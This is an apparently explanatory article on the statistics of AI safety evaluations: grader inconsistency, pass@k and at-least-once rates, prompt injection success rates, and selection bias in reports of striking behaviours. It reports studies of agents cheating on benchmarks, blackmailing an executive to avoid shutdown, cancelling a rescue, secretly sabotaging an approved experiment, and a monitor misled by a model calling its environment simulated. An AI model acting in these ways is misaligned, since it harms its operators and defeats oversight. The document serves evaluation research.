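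Sensitivity can also vary between models. Anthropic ran a separate monitor, designed to catch sabotage and reckless behavior, on the incident transcripts. It flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat it as simulated. With Mythos 5's reasoning removed from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about half of its actions too. Comparing the two models by the original flags would have made Mythos 5's case, the more serious one, look almost harmless.

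### Three cheating rates on Cybench

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent must find a secret string. Solutions to many of them are online, so an agent with internet access can look up the answer. In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode compared three measurements of how often this happens, including their own, which was the highest. The lowest came from Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the middle one came from the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues.

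| Source | Runs counted as cheating | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | 4 solved by cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | 16 successful runs with cheating | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 78 successful runs with any sign of cheating | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |

The three rates measure different things, which complicates the conclusion by Kouremetis and colleagues that the true scale of cheating is ten times what earlier audits suggested. Dreadnode ran 22 models once on each of 23 tasks, so its 78 cases are 15.4 percent of all 506 runs. Dividing by all runs, as CAISI does, reduces the gap between their rates from a factor of more than 120 to about 50.

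The definition of cheating also differs. CAISI counted only runs in which cheating produced the solution, while Dreadnode counted a success as cheating even if the agent had only searched for the challenge by name. Some of those agents could have solved the task anyway. When Dreadnode strictly forbade cheating, the number of successes without cheating rose from 132 to 174. This suggests that cheating was necessary for only about 36 of the original 210 successes, or 7 percent of all runs, which is still about 24 times CAISI's rate. The estimate is rough because each model tried each task only once per prompt, and forbidding cheating may have changed other behavior too.

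Differences in models, tools and tasks could account for much of the rest. CAISI tested older models, and only o3 and GPT-5 solved tasks by looking up answers. Dreadnode tested newer ones, gave them dedicated web search tools and used only tasks of medium difficulty. The share of tasks on which a model tried to cheat ranged from 0 to 65 percent, with the same detection method throughout. Neither audit found that DeepSeek-R1-0528, the one model in both, had solved a task by cheating. Instructions against cheating don't explain CAISI's low rate. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have discouraged cheating in their prompts, but CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench prompts had not forbidden looking up solutions.

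Missed cases probably contribute as well. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI models reviewed each transcript and gave confidence scores from 1 to 10. The audit counted detections with an average score of at least 5, and people checked every reported success. The human check removes false positives but cannot recover missed cases, so CAISI calls its rate a lower bound. Dreadnode found that its AI judge often overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so it added a keyword search. Running both detection methods on the same transcripts would show how much of the gap comes from detection, but nobody has done this.

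Testing a detector on known cases can overstate its sensitivity. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, which may be easier to spot than the cases nobody found. AISI presents its rates as lower bounds.

### Graders that change their verdicts

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave AI judges records of agents' actions and a written safety policy, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. When they ran the same input twice at temperature zero, the verdict changed 0.7 to 6.8 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

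If the 6.8 percent came from random errors spread evenly over all samples, each verdict would have a 3.5 percent chance of being wrong, which is 35 times a true rate of 0.1 percent. Real errors are less evenly spread, and Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so a judge may be more consistent on ordinary data.

Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed verdicts. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. Between 18 and 43 percent of the changes Weng and colleagues observed were on clear cases, under rewordings that three people had certified as equivalent. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes after rewording, but its verdicts differed between identical runs 6.3 percent of the time.

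Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces random errors but not consistent ones. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's statistical framework for telling the two apart. It models each score as a combination of effects from the grader, the model that wrote the response and the item, and can include interactions, such as a grader favoring responses from its own model family. In one example, graders seemed to disagree badly, but most of the disagreement came from differences in their average strictness. The examples all use simulated data, so they don't show how common grader inconsistency is.

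For rare behaviors, even a small change in the grader can look like a change in the model. If a new grading prompt raises the false positive rate from 1 to 2 percent, the measured rate in the original example rises from 1.09 to 2.09 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who changes the grader or its prompt should regrade the old model's samples before comparing that model with a new one.

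## Counting at least one occurrence in k attempts

A person who wants a harmful answer can repeat a request after a refusal. The per-sample rate understates their chances of getting one, so researchers also report the at-least-once-in-k rate, the probability that the behavior appears in one or more of k samples from the same prompt. Programmers call this rate pass@k when the behavior is a correct solution, and jailbreak researchers call it the attack success rate at k.

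### From one prompt to many

If a prompt has a per-sample rate of p, a single sample lacks the behavior with probability 1 − p. All of k independent samples lack it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the behavior appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When k × p is far below 1, the chance of at least one occurrence is close to k × p. At larger values, k × p is noticeably higher than that chance, because it is the expected number of occurrences and several can fall in the same set of samples. Angell and colleagues confuse the two in a footnote about a model that answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, but the chance of at least one is 63 percent, so 37 percent of days would have none.

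For a set of m prompts, the at-least-once-in-k rate is the average of the prompts' own rates:

(1/m) × Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ).

The share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts depends on how failures are spread across prompts, not only on the average per-sample rate. If every prompt fails 1 percent of the time, about 63 percent of prompts will fail at least once in 100 attempts. If one prompt in 100 always fails and the others never do, the average rate is still 1 percent, but only 1 percent of prompts will fail at least once, however many attempts there are. Any other set of prompts with the same average rate will give a share between these two.

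Real data usually lie between them too. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex model on the HumanEval programming problems. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with 100. If every problem had had a success rate of 28.8 percent, Codex would have solved 97 percent of them with ten samples each.

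The formula requires independent attempts. For agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged. If an agent deletes a colleague's file on its first run, it cannot delete that file on the second unless the researcher restores it.

### Estimating the rate from n samples

Suppose a researcher draws n samples from a prompt and c of them show the behavior. Chen and colleagues estimate the at-least-once-in-k rate as

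1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples, chosen from the n, that contain no hits. With 2 hits in 200 samples and k = 100, a random group of 100 misses the first hit with probability 100/200 and, if it does, misses the second with probability 99/199. It misses both 24.9 percent of the time, so the estimated probability of at least one hit in 100 attempts is 75.1 percent.

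The plug-in estimate, which puts the measured rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is too low on average. For the measured rate of 1 percent, it gives 63.4 percent. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. If the true per-sample rate is 1 percent, the correct answer is 63.4 percent. Over many repetitions with 200 samples each, the plug-in estimate averages 54.7 percent, while the formula of Chen and colleagues averages exactly 63.4 percent. They found that some of the plug-in's bias remains even when n is more than five times k. Because the bias shrinks as n grows, a model can appear to improve simply because someone drew more samples from it.

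An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. In this example, the standard error for one prompt is 30 percentage points with 200 samples. With 100 samples, the estimate for k = 100 is either 0 or 100 percent, and the standard error is 48 points. Averaging over many prompts reduces the error. The analyst can calculate one estimate per prompt and take the standard error across prompts, which accounts for the correlation between samples from the same prompt.

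The formula cannot be used when k is larger than n, because it is impossible to choose 100 different samples from 10. The plug-in formula still produces a number, but for a prompt with no hits it predicts no hits in any number of attempts, even though the true rate may be well above zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes subsets of the observed runs from the k future attempts that the estimate describes. Predicting results for more attempts than the data contain requires a fitted model, such as the beta-binomial or the beta mixtures of Tironi and colleagues.

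### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how far the at-least-once rate can rise. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, and drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one sample at temperature zero | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
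|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on k. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B after a few samples per request, but to more requests after 1,000. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times someone tries.

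The 1.6 and 74.0 percent figures differ in temperature as well as number of samples, since the lower one comes from the model's most likely answer at temperature zero. Chen and colleagues found in their coding tests that the best temperature rises with k, because more varied answers make at least one success more likely. For one of their models, it rose from 0.2 for one attempt to 0.8 for 100. An attacker who controls the temperature can raise it for the same reason.

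Second, when a request is judged by the worst of 10,000 answers, a single grading error can make it count as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63 percent of requests. A false positive rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to produce all of Olmo's 17.9 percent. The judge's errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower these figures, and the large differences between models suggest that many of the failures are real. But a researcher who reports an at-least-once rate for large k should have people read at least one flagged answer for each request.

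Small tests can easily miss rare failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) starts with a conventional test of three samples per prompt at temperature zero and reports the share of prompts with no failures. It then samples more heavily. If a prompt fails on average once in 1,000 samples, three samples have about a 0.3 percent chance of including a failure. As more samples are added for each prompt, the share of prompts with no failures can fall but not rise.

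### Why the growth often follows a power law

For a single prompt, the chance of seeing no hit in k attempts shrinks exponentially with k. The average of this chance over many prompts often falls much more slowly. In several studies, the share of prompts without a hit roughly followed a power law: it was proportional to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the spread of rates across prompts. Prompts with high rates produce a hit early. After many attempts, the prompts still without a hit are mostly those with very low rates, so progress slows.

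*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. The share of prompts without a hit after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. Suppose that near zero the density of prompts with rate p is c × p^(α−1), where c and α are constants. The share without a hit is then approximately

∫ e^(−pk) × c × p^(α−1) dp.

Substituting z = pk takes k out of the integral and leaves

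c × k^(−α) × ∫ e^(−z) × z^(α−1) dz.

The remaining integral is a constant, so the share of prompts without a hit falls in proportion to k^(−α). When α is smaller, more prompts have rates near zero and the share falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, conversely, a power law in k implies under mild conditions that the distribution of rates has this shape near zero. Their power law describes the negative logarithm of the at-least-once rate, which is almost the same as the share without a hit once most prompts have produced one.

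The table compares three sets of prompts, each with an average per-sample rate of 1 percent. In the middle column, the rates follow a beta distribution with α = 0.3.

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | Rates vary widely | One prompt in 100 always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.4% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 66% | 1% |
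| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 83% | 1% |

In the middle column, raising the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 halves the share of prompts without a hit, from 34 to 17 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on repeated attempts by small Pythia models to solve 128 math problems, and on repeated attempts to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the improvement was exponential, as the formula predicts. The averages followed a power law except for Llama 3 8B, whose at-least-once rate rose faster. All 159 requests succeeded against Llama within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise.

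This account also suggests forecasting results for large k by fitting a distribution to the per-prompt rates and calculating the curve from it. In simulations, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve, but the simulated data followed a power law by construction. As with the beta mixtures, the forecast depends on rates too low to measure. In Angell's experiment, 26 percent of requests drew no harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B in 10,000 samples. With 100,000 samples, that share would fall to 13 percent if the power law with α = 0.3 continued, but would stay at 26 percent if the model never answers those requests harmfully.

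### The case against pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) argues that researchers should stop using the at-least-once rate to rank models, mainly because it varies too much from one set of samples to the next, especially when k is close to n. The paper proposes a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate, with a credible interval, and would not declare a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The method also works for answers graded on more than two levels, such as those with partial credit.

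The Bayesian method and pass@k were tested on four math competitions, with 11 models and 80 attempts per question. The test counted how many attempts each method needed before its ranking of the models stopped changing and matched the final one. On one competition, the Bayesian method needed 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49.

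But the "final" ranking was by average success over all 80 attempts. Pass@k estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so disagreement with that ranking is not necessarily an error. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 40 percent of the time. A has the higher average, 50 percent against 40. With eight attempts per problem, A still solves 50 percent and B solves 98 percent. Even with unlimited data, someone who can check eight answers and keep the correct one would do better with B.

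Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the Bayesian method also ranks models in the same order as the plain average. It therefore adds only the credible interval, which can be badly wrong for rare behaviors. The method gives each prompt its own uniform prior, so a prompt with no hits in 10 samples gets an estimated rate of 1/12, or 8.3 percent. For 100 such prompts, the estimated average is also 8.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 6.8 to 9.8 percent. Yet with no hits in 1,000 samples, the upper limit for the average over those prompts is 0.3 percent. A hierarchical model avoids this error by pooling information across prompts.

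At-least-once-in-10 rates are still noisy when a study takes 10 samples per prompt, so it should not rank models by them without error bars.

### Choosing between the metrics

Which rate to report depends on who is making the attempts and whether they share a prompt. Here p̄ is the average per-sample rate.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How often does one user's request produce the behavior? | p̄ |
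| Can an attacker get it by repeating one request k times? | average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ |
| Will at least one of n agents on different tasks do it? | 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ |
| Will all k runs of the same task be safe? | average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ |

For a single user, p̄ should be an average over the requests users actually send. For a persistent attacker, k should be the number of attempts the attacker can make before someone notices or blocks the account. Larsen estimated how many queries an attacker would need, but only for the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant answer in 20. The lowest nonzero rate that 20 samples can show is 5 percent, or an average of 20 queries per compliant answer. The estimate therefore leaves out the prompts that would take an attacker hundreds or thousands of tries. Attackers who learn from each refusal do not make independent attempts, so they may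 succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

A fleet of agents needs a different formula because each agent usually has its own task. If the tasks are randomly selected, the chance that at least one of n agents misbehaves depends only on the average misbehavior rate across tasks. This no longer holds when all the agents see the same input, as can happen in a prompt injection attack. The attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an agent will read, and Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one such email to a thousand inboxes.

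Suppose one malicious email in 100 hijacks every agent that reads it and the others never work. If 100 agents each read a different email, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is hijacked. If they all read the same email, the chance is 1 percent, but in that case all 100 are hijacked. The expected number of hijacked agents is one in both cases, so an operator worried about simultaneous failure can't rely on the average alone.

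The metric in the last row of the table suits a company that wants an agent to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced it as pass^k. If c of n runs succeed, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimated chance that five runs all succeed is 55 percent. The plug-in formula gives 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and this time its bias overstates the agent's reliability. When "success" means a harmless answer, the metric equals one minus the at-least-once rate of harm.

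Requiring all k samples to be safe quickly becomes strict as k grows. For a 95 percent chance that 1,000 samples are all safe, the per-sample failure rate must be no higher than about 1 in 19,500. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 58,400 independent samples without a failure.

A model that is likely to succeed at least once in k attempts can still be unlikely to succeed on all k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest rate of succeeding at least once, 93.9 percent, but its estimated rate of succeeding on all 20 attempts was only 17.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on a single attempt but second for success on all 20, behind Claude Opus 5. The rates for all 20 attempts come from a plug-in formula, so they are probably somewhat too high.

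### Headlines that leave out k

A VentureBeat headline reported that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31 percent of the time before safeguards engaged. That figure is the share of individual attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also reports that at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of 129 test environments, or 63 percent.

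The next table shows how much the two rates differ in Anthropic's published tests of prompt injection. The last column gives the at-least-once rate that would follow if every scenario had the same per-attempt rate.

| Test and model | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | At least one success | If all rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 63% | 98% |
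| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 2.68% | 68% | 99.6% |
| Coding, Claude Sonnet 5 | 200 | 0.3% | 18% | 45% |
| Mixed tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20% | 38% |

The 63 percent for Opus 4.8 and the 68 percent for Opus 5 come from different tests, and the Opus 5 test had 20 times as many attempts, so the figures don't show that the newer model is easier to hijack. On the browser test that produced the 63 percent, Opus 5 failed in 3.7 percent of attempts and 11 of 129 environments.

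Readers also can't use the simple formula to convert one rate into the other. The last column is too high in every row because the attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. In a test of computer use with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts each, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in a single scenario. With extended reasoning turned on, 0.54 percent of all attempts succeeded, which is about 7.5 percent in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

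The two rates can rank the same settings differently. On the same computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14 percent of attempts and 7 of 14 scenarios with extended reasoning, and in 6.21 percent of attempts and 9 of 14 scenarios without it. A difference of two scenarios could easily be chance, but a developer could describe either setting as safer by choosing which rate to report.

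The ratio between two models' success rates also depends on k. Anthropic writes that an attack was ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5 (20.0 versus 2.0 percent). For a single attempt, the rates were 3.1 and 0.2 percent, a ratio of about 15.

Two results with the same k may still not be comparable, because the strength of the attacker and the details of the test also matter. Anthropic's July 2026 card reported that attacks on Opus 5 in the coding test succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1, the source of the table's coding figures, gives 2.68 percent and 27 of 40 for the same model and number of attempts.

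VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic's showed how success rates rise with repeated attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers on agents for often reporting a single-attempt rate based on one run and rarely stating the number of runs. The most useful thing a developer can publish is the number of samples and hits for each prompt. From these counts, readers can calculate the average per-sample rate and the at-least-once rate for every k up to the number of samples drawn.

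## Why the first reported rates of striking behaviors tend to be too high

Researchers often write about a behavior because it appeared more often than they expected. The first published rate is then a selected one, and the selection pushes it upward. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most. If p̂ is the measured rate and c is the lowest rate that anyone would report, the average reported rate is

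E(p̂ | p̂ ≥ c),

the expected value of the estimate given that it reached the threshold. This is higher than the true rate even if the estimate was unbiased before the selection.

### Reporting only the high results

Suppose many teams each draw 50 samples from a model that shows a behavior at a true rate of 2 percent, and a team publishes only if it sees the behavior at least three times.

| Hits in 50 samples | Measured rate | Share of teams | Published |
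|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36.4% | No |
| 1 | 2% | 37.2% | No |
| 2 | 4% | 18.6% | No |
| 3 | 6% | 6.1% | Yes |
| 4 or more | 8% or more | 1.8% | Yes |

About 8 percent of the teams publish, and their average rate is 6.5 percent, more than three times the true rate. None of them made a mistake in sampling or grading. Their average is too high because they publish only rates of at least 6 percent, which is already three times the true rate. If each team drew 500 samples and kept the same threshold, almost none would publish.

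A single team can produce the same bias by testing many scenarios and reporting the highest rate. For example, a team might write 100 scenarios that all have a true rate of 2 percent and draw 50 samples from each. The highest measured rate would average 8.3 percent, and it would be 8 percent or more about five times in six. With 500 samples per scenario, the average would fall to 3.7 percent.

Readers therefore need to know how many scenarios the team tried. At a true rate of 2 percent, the chance of four or more hits in 50 samples is 1.8 percent, so that result would be surprising if the team tried only one scenario. If the team tried 100, we should expect at least one such result.

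### Lucky scenarios and unusual ones

Real scenarios differ in how often they elicit a behavior, and this affects what we can learn from a replication. If five of the 100 scenarios elicit the behavior 40 percent of the time and the other 95 never do, the average rate is still 2 percent.

| Average measured rate | All scenarios at 2% | Five at 40%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the 100 scenarios | 8.3% | 48% |
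| That scenario with new samples | 2% | 40% |
| New scenarios of the same kind | 2% | 2% |

If all the scenarios have the same true rate, the one with the highest measured rate came out on top by chance, and sampling it again will show the error. If their true rates differ, the chosen scenario really does have a high rate, and a replication with the same prompt will confirm it. But that rate is still twenty times the average for scenarios of that kind, and only testing new scenarios will show this.

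### Exaggeration ratios and sign errors

In psychology and medicine, results have often had to be statistically significant to get noticed. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of the resulting errors. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. The sign error rate is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. Both depend on power and can be calculated directly when the estimate is normally distributed.

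| Power | True effect in standard errors | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.1 | about 1 in a million |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 17% | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| 6% | 0.25 | 9.7 | 24% |

The last row comes from one of Gelman and Carlin's examples. A study before the 2012 US election reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls had moved so little during the campaign that Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous guess for the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a study with that standard error would find a significant difference only 6 percent of the time, and those significant estimates would be almost ten times too large on average.

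Comparisons of rare behaviors have the same problem. With 520 prompts per model, even if one model has no failures, the other must have at least six for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test. If the true rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, the measured improvement must therefore be at least 1.15 percentage points to be significant, which is more than twice the true difference of 0.5 points.

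In a small study, noise can push a small effect over the significance threshold. Researchers sometimes find a significant result from such a study especially impressive because the odds were against it, which *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes as a fallacy.

Low power has been common in at least one field, neuroscience. In 2013, Katherine Button and colleagues took the summary effects from 48 neuroscience meta-analyses as the true effects and calculated the power of the 730 studies they covered. According to *Power-up*, a later reanalysis, the median was 21 percent, which implies an exaggeration ratio of about 2.2. For neuroimaging, *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* gives a median of 8 percent, which implies a ratio of about 4.7. Actual power may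 have been even lower, because a meta-analysis of exaggerated results is likely to overstate the true effect. Button's figures are evidence that conditions favored exaggeration, but they don't measure how exaggerated any particular study was.

The exaggeration ratio has critics. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised that Gelman does not use the method that the 2014 article firmly recommends. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, had explained that he prefers not to summarize results by statistical significance. The ratio also depends on a guess about the true effect, so it is better suited to planning a study than to correcting a published number. But the underlying bias does not depend on significance testing, because a researcher who publishes whatever looks alarming also applies an unwritten threshold.

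### Eight questions about emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small set of examples) on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the much-quoted rate of 20 percent came from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterward because they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

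The selected questions gave a rate 3.3 times as high as the preregistered ones. In AI safety research, this is the most direct evidence of the bias, and readers can see it only because Betley's team published both rates.

Chance probably explains little of this gap, since the questions themselves differ. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. In a new run with GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein compared a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code and scored their answers from 0 to 100. The two models' scores differed by 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 on the 48.

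The insecure model scored almost the same on both sets, 84.1 and 83.4. The gap differed because the secure model scored 95.7 on the eight questions and 89.9 on the 48. The selection seems to have favored questions that an ordinary model rarely answers objectionably, so the bad answers stood out. Two of the eight, about the model's wish and about ruling the world, had gaps of 32.1 and 29.9 points. The other six had an average gap of 6.9 points, close to that of the registered set.

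The rate on the same eight questions also fell. Schreiber and Goldstein classified 7.5 percent of the insecure model's answers as misaligned, down from 20 percent originally, compared with 0.2 percent for the secure model. The choice of questions cannot explain this fall. The original training run may have produced an unusually misaligned model, or the two teams may have graded differently. Grading alone can make this much difference. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different AI graders and cutoffs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

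Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9 percent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 percent did after training on toilet humor and similar themes. A rate of 6 percent is therefore hard to interpret without a control model. Betley's team had a control, the secure model, and its rate of 0.2 percent in the later run suggests that ordinary fine-tuning was not the main cause of the misalignment in GPT-4o.

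Later rates are not always lower. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent for models trained on medical, financial and sports data, using 168 prompts with eight samples each. These models had different training data, so the results do not replicate the original 20 percent, but they show that high rates can occur on a much larger set of prompts. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The evidence that emergent misalignment exists is strong, but the size of the effect depends so much on the model, data, questions and grader that no single rate describes it.

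### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment examined AI agents acting against their operators. In its best-known scenario, an agent with access to company email learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

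The researchers had designed the situation to produce this result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) notes that they acknowledge this in the study's supplementary material. The scenario put the agent under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. Anthropic called another of its scenarios, in which the agent could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived".

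*From 8B to Frontier*, an independent rerun with 100 runs per condition, found blackmail rates of 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 99 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both higher than the original figures. If the original rates had been high by luck, they would have tended to fall in the rerun, so sampling luck was not the problem. The rates were real for that scenario, but they changed greatly when the same models faced different scenarios.

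| Model | Blackmail | Leaking secrets | Canceling a rescue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

Reporting only the worst scenario would give Qwen a rate more than double its average across the three scenarios, but would hardly change DeepSeek's. All three scenarios came from a search for misbehavior, so even the averages don't estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary work. Nobody has measured how much the search raised the 2025 rates. Doing so would require a record of the scenarios the researchers tried and abandoned, or a random sample of comparable situations from real use.

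The follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describes its search more explicitly. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated deployments, ran them with an automated auditor and read the transcripts for compelling failures. They then ran each chosen scenario 20 times on each model to estimate how often the failure recurs. In one scenario, an agent objects to an AI experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

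The 95 percent Wilson interval for Gemini is 34 to 74 percent, so the behavior clearly recurs. But the researchers had refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a different version might have elicited similar failures from other models. A scenario refined against Kimi might have reversed the order. They therefore present the result as evidence about this scenario only and advise against using it to rank models. Refining a scenario against a model does not guarantee a high rate, since Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the experiment secretly, although it interfered openly in eight runs.

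### Existence and prevalence

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its operators, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without counting how often the apes combined signs meaninglessly. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted all the signs his own chimpanzee made, he found that its trainers had unconsciously prompted many of them, and the excitement about ape language soon faded.

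Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the scheming literature also lacks a denominator. Papers may report how often a behavior occurred, but they often focus on a few vivid transcripts. Contrived scenarios also reveal little about how often a model would behave that way in practice. The researchers suggest testing whether a model that wavers over a shutdown command wavers just as much when given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it does, its response to the shutdown command may reflect confusion more than a wish to survive.

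Researchers who build such scenarios reply that they are trying to show that a behavior can occur. Summerfield and colleagues quote an earlier study of a simulated stock trader that hid its insider trading, in which the researchers explicitly declined to estimate how likely the behavior was in practice. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* adds that knowing which framings produce bad behavior is useful even when the framings are artificial. If a developer has trained a model never to blackmail anyone, one verified case shows that the training failed, and searching for the worst scenario is the right way to find such a case.

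Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but they object that a single event may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and only a repeated pattern can distinguish the two. Repeated runs address this objection, as in the 20 experiments of which 11 were sabotaged. They don't address the objection about how common the behavior is, because they all use the same scenario.

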